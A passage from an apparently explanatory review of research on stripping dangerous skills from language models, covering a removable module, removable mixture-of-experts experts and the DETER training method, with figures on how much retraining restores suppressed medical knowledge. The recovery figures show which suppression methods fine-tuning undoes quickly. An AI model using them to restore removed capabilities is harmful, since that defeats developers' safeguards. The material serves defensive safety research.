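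Whether GRAM removes or masks a skill depends on what the developer does with the module. A company that switches the module off for most customers and on for a vetted laboratory still has a model with the skill. If the company publishes the weights without the module, the model people download may lack the skill. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic had not used the method in its production models when they published the work in July 2026.

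*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that have already learned the dangerous material. It uses mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Further training directs dangerous text to new experts that the developer can remove. The original experts train only on general text, so their existing dangerous knowledge should decay. This is less reliable than never teaching them the material, because a model can keep an ability long after it stops showing it, as Luo and colleagues found.

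### Training against a subject from the start

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent, the unlearning method that makes chosen text less probable. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

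They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took, as a multiple of the number needed by a model trained on filtered documents.

| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
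| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

At the largest size, the models lost little other knowledge. Their prediction of general text hardly changed, and their performance on biology questions fell only slightly more than with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used somewhat different settings for the largest models, so the last row is not perfectly comparable with the rest of the trend.

A model trained with DETER is slower to learn medicine than one trained without the medical documents. But intervening early doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. In one variant, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each step. The model became far worse at medical text, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

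In absolute terms, the models needed little retraining. At the largest size, the filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens and the DETER model after 2.09 million, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens. The two studies used different models, filters and tests. The test matters because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common terms, long before it can answer a specific question. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's DETER models scored lower than the document-filtered ones throughout retraining, but by the end they had lost their advantage over token filtering.
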